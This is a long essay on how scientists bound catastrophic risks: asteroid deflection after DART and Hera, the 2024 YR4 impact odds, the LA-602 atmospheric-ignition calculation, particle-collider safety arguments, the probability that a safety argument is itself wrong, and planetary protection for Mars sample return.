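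ESA released Hera's first images of Dimorphos on 25 November 2026. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* describes a crater that spans the asteroid's full width and has flattened one face. *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face*, which ESA published in December, also describes an entire side as a flattened crater. The boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in DART's pictures. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos, but it now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of boulders orbit the pair. ESA described these boulders as a few metres across, while a Hera scientist quoted by Astronomy Now said they ranged from the size of a football to the size of a washing machine.

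| Prediction | Year | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The period changes by more than 10 minutes | 2022 | Correct (33 minutes) |
| β is between 1 and 5 (simulations) | 2022 | Correct |
| β is at least 3 (laboratory impacts) | 2022 | Probably too high, but the mass will decide |
| Dimorphos does not break apart | 2022 | Correct |
| If Dimorphos is very weak, the crater may be large enough to reshape it | 2022 | Correct |
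| The whole body deforms and no conventional crater forms | 2024 | One face became a crater, and the rest looks unchanged |

The 2024 prediction was partly right. The crater is far too large to be an ordinary bowl, as expected in very weak material, but the images so far do not support deformation of the whole body. They cannot exclude small changes, because at 2.7 metres per pixel Dimorphos is only about 56 pixels wide. Kurosawa and Takada predict that debris fell back over the entire surface in a layer at least half a metre thick, which would leave boulders larger than a metre only partly buried. Such a layer could be hard to see at this resolution.

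Scientists had also partly anticipated the tumbling. In 2021 Harrison Agrusa and other specialists in asteroid motion calculated that the impact could set Dimorphos tumbling if it had certain shapes, and that it would be especially prone to roll about its long axis. At ESA's briefing, Raducan compared the motion to a rolling barrel. The orbiting boulders did surprise Hera's scientists, who now have to steer the spacecraft around them. A second spacecraft sent to push an asteroid again after a weak first deflection might face the same hazard.

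Hera can still test several predictions. Song and colleagues expect a density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) finds that 96% of the tracked boulders' momentum went south, out of the orbital plane. Their recoil should have tilted the orbit enough to carry Dimorphos nearly 20 metres above and below its old plane. Gibson (2026), in *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, reports that Hera will approach to about 13 kilometres in December and is due to release two small satellites in January 2027, one carrying a radar to probe an asteroid's interior.

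### From one asteroid to others

Because momentum is conserved, a spacecraft that hits an asteroid squarely will produce a β (the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings) of at least 1, whatever the asteroid is made of, provided the asteroid stays in one piece. Planners knew this before DART. DART added one measurement of the extra momentum from ejected debris, for one weak rubble pile.

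The extra momentum from ejecta could decide whether a mission works. A small push along an asteroid's path changes the time it takes to go round the Sun, so its displacement grows to roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. Consider the case of a 300-metre asteroid with the lower density now estimated for Dimorphos, hit by a copy of DART 20 years before it is due to reach Earth. If β is 2, the asteroid's speed changes by 0.33 millimetres per second and it ends up about 600 kilometres off its original course. Moving it by the radius of the Earth would take about ten such spacecraft, or about 20 if β were 1.

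A planner who assumed that every asteroid would have Dimorphos's β could get only half the expected push. Impacts into pumice, a very porous rock, have given β values between 1.0 and 1.7, though at a third of DART's speed. Cheng and colleagues left open whether β exceeds 2 for a wide range of asteroids. With enough warning, planners could send a scout first, or push the asteroid again if the first push was too weak.

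Extending the DART result to larger asteroids of similar make-up is better justified. A larger asteroid's gravity pulls more debris back, which reduces the recoil. But Song and colleagues found that debris faster than a metre per second supplied 71% of the recoil in their representative model, though it made up only 4% of the debris by mass. The escape speed from Dimorphos is about nine centimetres per second, and it grows in proportion to diameter if density stays the same. Debris moving at a metre per second would therefore escape from an asteroid ten times as wide. This argument assumes that the impact would throw out the same fast debris, and that debris depends mainly on the material near the point of impact.

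### Nuclear deflection

Stickle and colleagues put the size limit for deflecting an asteroid by impact at several hundred metres across, or about a kilometre with decades of warning. For larger asteroids or shorter warnings, the main proposal is to explode a nuclear device nearby. Its X-rays would heat a thin layer of the surface so fast that the layer would vaporise and fly off, and the recoil would push the asteroid away.

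Nobody has tried to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear explosion. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The evidence about this method comes from simulations and from experiments on very small targets. American weapons laboratories run some of the simulations and check their codes against old nuclear tests.

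In 2024 physicists at Sandia reported an experiment with the Z machine, which produces intense bursts of X-rays. They hung pieces of quartz and glass-like silica, each about 12 millimetres wide, from thin foil in a vacuum. The burst destroyed the foil, which left the samples floating free, and vaporised their surfaces. The escaping vapour pushed the samples to about 70 metres per second. The physicists calculated that the method could deflect asteroids up to about four kilometres across.

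An asteroid of that size is more than 300,000 times as wide as the samples. The experiment supports the first step of the argument, in which X-rays vaporise a mineral and the vapour pushes on what remains. It did not test how a loose pile of rubble responds to the shock, or the effect of the neutrons a nuclear device also emits. The DART impact on Dimorphos gives a reason for caution about the rubble, because scientists knew the spacecraft's mass and speed almost exactly and still disagreed for four years about whether it had left a crater.

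Breaking an asteroid apart is another option when time is short. In 2021 Patrick King and colleagues simulated a one-megaton explosion at an asteroid 100 metres across, two months before it was due to hit, and found that less than 0.1% of its mass reached Earth. A harmless test on another asteroid is physically possible, as it was for DART, so the obstacles to testing are mainly legal and political.

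### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and changing odds

A deflection mission also depends on a forecast of where the asteroid is going. Astronomers in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and within weeks they could not rule out an impact on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the impact probability passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever recorded for an asteroid of its size or larger. The estimate fell to 0.004% less than a week later.

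This rise and fall in impact probability is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. Suppose observations show only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, covers 1% of the line. If more observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to about 3%. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the probability drops almost to zero. If the estimates are sound, about 97 in 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss.

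Governments had agreed in advance how to respond to such impact probabilities. A probability above 1% triggered a notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, and space agencies began to discuss possible missions through a United Nations-endorsed group. They waited for more data before recommending one. Waiting did little harm while telescopes could still observe the asteroid, but it was moving away, and most would soon be unable to see it until 2028. If the probability had stayed at 3%, agencies might have had to start building a spacecraft before they knew whether they needed it.

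They would also have had to design it for an asteroid of unknown mass. Early estimates of the diameter ran from 40 to 90 metres. Since mass grows with the cube of the diameter, a 90-metre asteroid would have about 11 times the mass of a 40-metre one, even at the same density. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the estimate to about 60 metres, but the density remained unknown.

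The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, where an impact could have thrown debris towards satellites. Engineers who studied ways to prevent this judged deflection impractical, but found launch dates for missions to break the asteroid up. In February 2026 astronomers observed it again with the Webb telescope, and their updated estimate of its orbit ruled out an impact on the Moon.

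## Ruling out catastrophe from physical theory: the first atomic bomb and particle colliders

NASA could test a deflection on a harmless asteroid, but the builders of the first atomic bomb had no safe way to test whether it would ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told a small group in Berkeley, California, that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to become head of the Los Alamos laboratory, traveled halfway across the country to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton.

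Hans Bethe, another member of the group, worked through the problem and found such a reaction extremely unlikely. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), physicists could not yet call it impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

### The energy balance

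Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in August 1946, in the classified Los Alamos report LA-602. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and they calculated whether burning air would do the same.

The physicists first estimated the energy that fusion would release. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so two of them fuse only if they collide very hard or get through the barrier by quantum tunneling. Wherever the physicists were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most the reaction could yield, and in one version of the calculation they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react.

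The loss comes from electrons. Fusion products share their energy with the electrons in the hot air, which then give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists defined

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

and the air can ignite only where this ratio falls below 1. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it shrank as the temperature rose. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their "disquieting" result that it was only about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV.

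That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to only about a million degrees. Fusion is far slower at that temperature. Heating the air to the dangerous range would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the hot electrons would lose additional energy by colliding with the light passing through such a large fireball.

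Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In October 1945 Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk was greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists at Trinity had been extrapolating further from known facts.

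Bethe was more confident about the extrapolation. The nuclei in heated air would collide at lower energies than physicists normally used in the laboratory, and the theory for low energies had agreed with every experiment on light nuclei. Extrapolating to higher energies would have been riskier, because new phenomena were likely to appear there.

Stars provided a natural analogue because they contain the same elements as air and water, at a central temperature then estimated at about 20 million degrees. Hydrogen fuses with carbon in the Sun so slowly that using up the carbon would take millions of years, about 100 trillion times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small hot region of air or water cools almost at once. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, since astronomers had worked out the temperatures inside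 stars from theory.

The experimental basis came in the 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975 the Livermore laboratory recalculated the problem by computer, and its director described the result in a letter, Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. The team simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the largest ever set off, and made the nuclei react far more readily than the measurements allowed. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Two Livermore physicists later calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the real ocean contains.

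### Compton's "three in a million"

None of this work produced a probability, but a famous one became associated with it. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. In Buck's account, about three in a million was the highest chance of vaporising the Earth that Compton would accept, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

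In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), the physicist Adrian Kent looked for the figure's origin and found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive a probability. He nevertheless infers that Compton made the remark, because Compton had good reason to correct Buck if it was wrong and is not known to have done so. This is weak evidence, since Compton died in 1962 and people often leave mistakes in the popular press uncorrected. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place at all, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

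Bethe rejected the figure but gave two different explanations for it. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations, in an interview published by Horgan (2015) in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

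Physicists also spoke loosely about the likelihood of ignition. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than "impossible". In a recording on Web of Stories, Teller recalled that later work had improved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions", but he did not describe a calculation behind either number. Horgan gives Compton's figure as one in three million, one-ninth of Buck's.

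Despite the usual story, there is no good evidence that anyone calculated the number or that it influenced the decision to test. Buck published it 14 years after Trinity, and Compton may have named it as a risk he would have accepted. People still cite it, including in proposals that AI companies make a similar calculation.

### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos physicists got a related problem wrong when they predicted the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The bomb contained two forms of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to produce fuel for fusion and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also broke up the lithium-7, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the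 boat's crew died.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo as an example of a model that failed although the theory behind it was sound. The designers understood nuclear reactions but left one out of their model, even though they were working in a hard science on an experiment they knew to be dangerous.

An error of a factor of 2.5 would cancel a safety factor of 1.6, but it would make no difference at a million degrees, where the margin was enormous. The calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers needed the right total, so leaving out any reaction would make their answer wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit on the energy gain, which they set by counting every contact between nuclei as a reaction. An overlooked nitrogen reaction could hardly have pushed the gain above that limit, but an overlooked way for the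 air to keep its heat could have invalidated the argument, which is close to the doubt they recorded.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders raise the same worry, but they involve physics that nobody yet fully understands. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, began running in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, followed in 2008. Critics feared three kinds of disaster.

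- Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A collision might make a strangelet, a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert the whole planet.
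- In some theories with extra dimensions, gravity is strong enough at short range for a collider to make tiny black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once, but a stable one might slowly swallow the Earth.

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. To compare them with a collider, a physicist first calculates how much energy is available to make new particles. Two equal beams that meet head-on can use all of their energy. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so it needs far more to begin with. For a proton of mass m striking another at rest,

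cosmic-ray energy ≈ (collision energy)² / (2mc²)

The LHC's designers planned for collisions of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and a proton's rest energy (mc²) is about 0.00094 TeV. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton therefore needs about 100,000 TeV to match an LHC collision. Astronomers have detected cosmic rays with more than 1,000 times that energy.

The next step is to count how often the same collisions happen in nature. Suppose a particular collision has happened in nature a trillion times as often as it will in the collider, and no disaster followed. By the rule of three, the total risk from running the collider is below about three in a trillion, provided the natural and collider collisions are equally dangerous. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, to argue against the vacuum disaster. The argument is weaker for the heavy nuclei that RHIC collides,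 because physicists are less sure how many high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei.

### Closing the gap with dense stars

Cosmic rays and colliders can make products that move at very different speeds. If a 100,000 TeV cosmic ray and a proton in the atmosphere merged into a single object, it would travel within about three metres per second of the speed of light and might pass through the Earth before doing anything. At a collider the momenta of the two beams cancel, so some products could move more slowly than the 11 kilometres per second needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and these would stay inside the planet. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays therefore does not show that slow products are harmless.

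For strangelets, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz avoided this problem by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced, and new stars would later absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy those stars, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. From the observed number of explosions, the physicists put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

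In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether black holes made in a particle collider could endanger the Earth. As Ord and colleagues describe it, their case for safety has three layers. First, several physical theories predict that small black holes evaporate almost at once. Second, if those theories are wrong, electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have slowed down inside the Earth, which has survived. Third, the Earth's survival would not rule out danger from black holes that quickly lose their charge, because those made by cosmic rays could pass through harmlessly while slower ones made in a collider could be dangerous, but known physics suggests that a black hole that could not evaporate could not lose its charge either.

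The last argument assumes that both of those have failed. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. If the extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. If it could grow faster, black holes like it would also quickly destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes that cosmic rays would produce. But astronomers observe old white dwarfs and neutron stars. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

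### Whether survival counts as evidence

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap in 2005. A clean record is normally evidence against a high risk, because a high risk would probably have caused a failure. But nobody would survive the destruction of their own planet to record it. Even if most planets were destroyed, the few remaining observers would all find that their own had survived, so they would have much the same evidence as people in a safe universe.

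The dates at which planets form offer a way around this. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had much time to occur. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of how quickly planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year. Their correction depends on that model and on a method of reasoning about observers that philosophers still dispute.

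Ord and colleagues stress that RHIC had run for five years before anyone noticed this gap. The gap matters less for disasters that would destroy distant stars, because people could still exist to observe them. Counts of exploding stars and the ages of white dwarfs therefore avoid most of the problem. The probability of a vacuum disaster is harder to bound, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would give no warning before it arrived.

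The LHC's own record adds little evidence of safety. By the rule of three, fifteen years without a disaster would rule out only a risk above 20% per year. The record would also look clean to any observer whatever the risk, because a disaster would leave no survivors.

### How small a bound has to be

The RHIC studies showed that physicists can calculate an upper limit on a risk and then misjudge what it means. Dar's group wrote that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, but if the risk were at their limit of two in a billion per year, one disaster would be expected in that time.

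In a separate review for Brookhaven, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and colleagues derived bounds from the survival of the Moon. In the first version, they described a bound of one in 5,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them, and tightened their bounds for ten years of running to between about one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Kent reports that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version in October 2002.

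Kent multiplied the bounds by the number of people at risk. For Dar's group, the risk over ten years was below two in 100 million, and the world had about six billion people, so

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules for nuclear waste allowed a risk of about one in a million per year of an event that might kill around five people. Scaled to the world's population, the same standard would allow a risk of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, and Kent would set the limit lower still to account for future generations. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

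This objection is partly valid if anyone reads 120 as a forecast. A bound is only an upper limit on the risk, and if the accepted physics is right, the risk is zero. But Kent's calculation is a fair test of whether the bound would be reassuring by itself, as both groups had first claimed. Busza's group later relied more on the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets, and Kent considered that position defensible.

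### The chance that the argument is wrong

The theoretical arguments could themselves be mistaken, and Ord and colleagues give a formula for including this possibility. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument for safety is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Write P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true. The probability that both are true is P(X|A) × P(A), and the same rule applies to the other term. This gives

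P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is wrong is one in 1,000, and the risk if it is wrong is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term.

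| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

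Making the calculated risk 1,000 times smaller does not help if the other two numbers stay the same. The correction matters mainly for claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely, since it makes no practical difference to a risk of one in ten.

An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it, which was a failure of theory. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the calculations go wrong independently of the rest, the chance that the argument is sound is

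P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical publishing in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat a retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a flawed paper may never be retracted. They also count about 30 steps in the strangelet argument by Dar's group. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

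### Objections to the formula

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so critics have to question the inputs. The hardest to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, because a paper can contain a serious mistake and still reach a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues admitted that we have very little idea what this value should be. They calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without further argument, and concluded that the safety report of the time should not be treated as final.

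For some disasters, physicists can supply part of that argument. A strangelet disaster requires that strange matter is stable, that negatively charged strangelets exist, and that the collider produces one that survives and keeps growing. If the argument against one of these conditions is wrong, the arguments against the others can still hold. But physicists can't simply multiply the five small probabilities, because a single error in the theory of strange matter could affect several of them.

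A large margin also helps, because an argument can correctly show that the air will not burn even if some of its numbers are wrong. Most arithmetic errors would not overturn a conclusion that holds by a factor of 100 trillion. Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible still depends on the physics being right, but it depends much less on the precision of each step than a prediction of a bomb's yield does.

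Another objection is that ignorance could make the true risk lower than the calculated one as well as higher. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Some people fear that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so refusing to drop it seems equally likely to end in one. A collider differs because physicists have proposed mechanisms, however doubtful, by which it could cause a disaster.

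Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported estimate of one in a billion should be left unchanged, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

Using independent arguments reduces the risk from a flawed argument. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of disaster when both fail is one in 1,000, argument error adds one in a billion to the total risk. But if a shared assumption makes the second argument fail in a tenth of the cases where the first does, it adds one in 10 million. Kent warns of this overlap in the arguments about RHIC, because physicists needed theory to derive a bound on the risk from the Moon's survival.

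Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a separate "red team" try to show that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. This check works for asteroids, because small impacts are frequent enough to count. It is much less useful for a vacuum bubble or a black hole that destroys the planet, because the theories that predict these disasters do not predict any smaller accidents.

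## Planetary protection: contamination between worlds

Planetary protection means the precautions space agencies take against carrying life between worlds. Forward contamination occurs when a spacecraft takes microbes from Earth to another world, and backward contamination occurs when it brings unknown organisms to Earth. Physicists who assessed colliders knew which particles would collide, but agencies that plan to bring rocks back from Mars do not know whether Mars has life, what that life would be made of, or whether it could survive on Earth.

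The Outer Space Treaty, which more than 100 countries have joined, requires its members to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds by material from Earth and of Earth by material from other worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a detailed policy, and agencies write their own engineering requirements to match it.

### Counting microbes on the way out

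If Earth microbes settled on another world, scientists might never be able to tell whether life they found there was native. Jupiter's moon Europa is a particular worry because it probably has an ocean under its ice. COSPAR requires the chance that a mission delivers a live microbe able to grow there to be less than 1 in 10,000.

Nobody can check this by putting microbes into Europa's ocean, since the test would itself be the contamination. In the 1960s the physicist Sidney Coleman and the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a way to calculate the chance. A simplified version for Europa is

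N × c × r × a × g

where N is the number of live microbes on the spacecraft at launch, c the fraction that survive the cruise, r the fraction of those that survive the radiation near Jupiter, a the chance of reaching liquid water, and g the chance that a microbe grows once it is there. The product is the average number of microbes that grow, and the chance of at least one cannot be higher than this average.

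Suppose a million microbes leave Earth, one in 1,000 survives the cruise, one in 1,000 of those survives the radiation, and the chance of reaching water is one in 100. The conclusion then depends on g.

| Chance of growth (g) | Result | Against the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | Passes easily |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 1 (every microbe grows) | 1 in 100 | Fails by a factor of 100 |

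The same thing happens with a published calculation. In 2000 a US committee calculated an example for Europa with four classes of microbe and got a total of 3.8 in 100,000, which is within the limit. Its factors for survival and growth on Europa together divided the total by a million. If they had divided it by only 1,000, the total would have been 3.8 in 100, or 380 times the limit.

In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council rejected the method for icy worlds. It thought that only the chance of landing at an active site, where surface material can reach the ocean, could possibly be known to within a few powers of ten. The starting number of microbes was also doubtful, because NASA's standard test counts heat-resistant spores that grow in a laboratory dish, and biologists have grown less than 1% of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature.

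The committee also objected that the factors depend on each other. If the cruise kills all but one microbe in 1,000, the survivors are likely to be the toughest, and radiation near Jupiter may kill few of them. Multiplying the two fractions as if they were independent could make the result almost 1,000 times too low. This is the same mistake as ignoring common-cause failures in a reactor.

Another dependence can instead make the formula overestimate the risk. Suppose 1,000 living microbes reach Europa on a spacecraft that has a one in 100,000 chance of landing at an active site. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100. But the microbes all land together, so the chance that any of them reaches the ocean is at most one in 100,000. The committee saw no defensible way to repair the formula and proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead. A mission can skip the strict procedures if current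 data indicate that any one of these statements is true.

- The destination has no liquid water.
- It lacks a chemical element that life on Earth needs.
- Its physical conditions are too extreme for any known organism.
- It has no source of chemical energy that microbes could use.
- The chance that the spacecraft touches a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000.
- It lacks the complex nutrients that dried-out, irradiated microbes would need to recover.

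If none is true, the seventh question is whether moderate heating of the spacecraft's sealed parts would kill everything able to grow there. If not, engineers must sterilise much more thoroughly or managers must cancel the mission.

One probability remains in the list because geologists can estimate it from how much of the surface is active. The other questions require a scientific consensus but no number, which avoids multiplying guesses together. The drawback is that a single mistaken "yes" clears a dirty spacecraft. COSPAR did not adopt the scheme outright, and its rules for Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus were still probabilistic when *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* reviewed them in 2019.

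COSPAR allows a Mars lander that looks for living organisms to carry at most 30 spores on its surfaces, or its builders may apply that limit only to the parts that handle samples. Engineers can count spores, and different laboratories can compare their results. The count misses organisms that will not grow in a dish.

### Where "one in a million" came from

The limit for returning material from Mars applies to the escape of a particle, whether or not anything lives on it. The European requirement, which Stoll (2026) quotes in *2025 ESF MSR study*, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre) or more across enters Earth's environment in the 100 years after the samples leave Mars. The rule also covers particles of the spacecraft that have been exposed to Martian material.

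The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) traces the one in a million figure to a 1973 American notice about risks too small to regulate. The US Food and Drug Administration then adopted it as the highest lifetime risk that was "essentially zero", apparently without consulting experts widely. Other regulators copied the figure but applied it to different risks, such as the lifetime risk of cancer or the yearly risk of death. Hospitals accept a one in a million chance that a sterilised instrument still carries a live microbe, and the American guideline on sterilisation calls that choice "strictly arbitrary".

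In 1999 John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer, set a limit of one in a million in a draft requirement for Mars samples. Governments and the public already accepted that number elsewhere, and it was strict enough to expose design and cost problems early. He set the particle size at 0.2 micrometres because microbiologists treated air or liquid as sterile once it had passed through a filter that fine.

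The particle size limit has a better scientific basis than the probability. By 2012 biologists had found free-living microbes 0.12 micrometres wide. The European Science Foundation also wanted to stop anything like a virus, and the smallest viruses measured about 0.017 micrometres. Its study group therefore cut the limit to 0.01 micrometres, which reduced the volume of the smallest forbidden particle by a factor of 8,000. The group would tolerate the release of one particle of up to 0.05 micrometres if independent reviewers agreed that engineers could do no better at reasonable cost. A 2025 review kept all these figures and called the one in a million threshold "a practical convention", according to Stoll.

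### Containing an unknown hazard

The release criterion limits only one part of the risk:

P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm if released)

Engineers can estimate the first term from the design of seals and capsules. Estimating the second would require knowing whether Mars has life, whether the samples contain any, and how it would fare on Earth. The European Science Foundation concluded that nobody can estimate the second term from observed frequencies, although experts share the view that it is low. It compared the case with Ulysses, a solar probe launched in 1990 with plutonium on board, for which both numbers were available. Reviewers had put the highest added cancer risk to any one person at 1.5 in a million if the fuel escaped. With a chance of less than one in 100,000 that it would escape and cause a fatal cancer, the risk fell to 1.5 in 100 billion.

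The second term can't exceed 1, so the total risk stays below one in a million if the containment works as calculated. This is a weak bound for a catastrophe. By the test Kent applied to colliders, a release certain to kill all eight billion people would mean 8,000 expected deaths. If only one release in a million would kill everyone, the expected deaths would fall to 0.008. The criterion is therefore reassuring only to someone who already thinks Martian organisms would probably be harmless.

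There are reasons to think a Martian organism would struggle on Earth. It would be adapted to cold, dry conditions, and oxygen would poison it if it had never been exposed to it. It would also have to compete with microbes already adapted to Earth. The biologist Joshua Lederberg saw no way to settle whether a Martian microbe could cause disease, because it would not be adapted to infect people, but human immune systems would not be equipped to fight it either.

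Containment is attractive because it can work even if no one knows what the samples contain. COSPAR requires a mission to "break the chain of contact" with Mars, so that nothing that has touched Mars returns to Earth uncontained. Designers planned to seal the samples inside several containers in space. COSPAR also calls for reviews before launch, before the spacecraft leaves Mars, and before it is committed to entering Earth's atmosphere, so controllers can still decide against bringing it down.

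Martian dust on the outside of a returning spacecraft is harder to rule out. Sensors can't confirm sterility to one part in a million, so engineers argue indirectly, from the heat of re-entry or from sterilising the surface beforehand. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces*, published in May 2026, gives a further reason for confidence, because conditions in low Mars orbit can disable microbes on dust within a few Martian days. Applying this result to Martian life assumes that a Martian microbe would be about as fragile as one from Earth.

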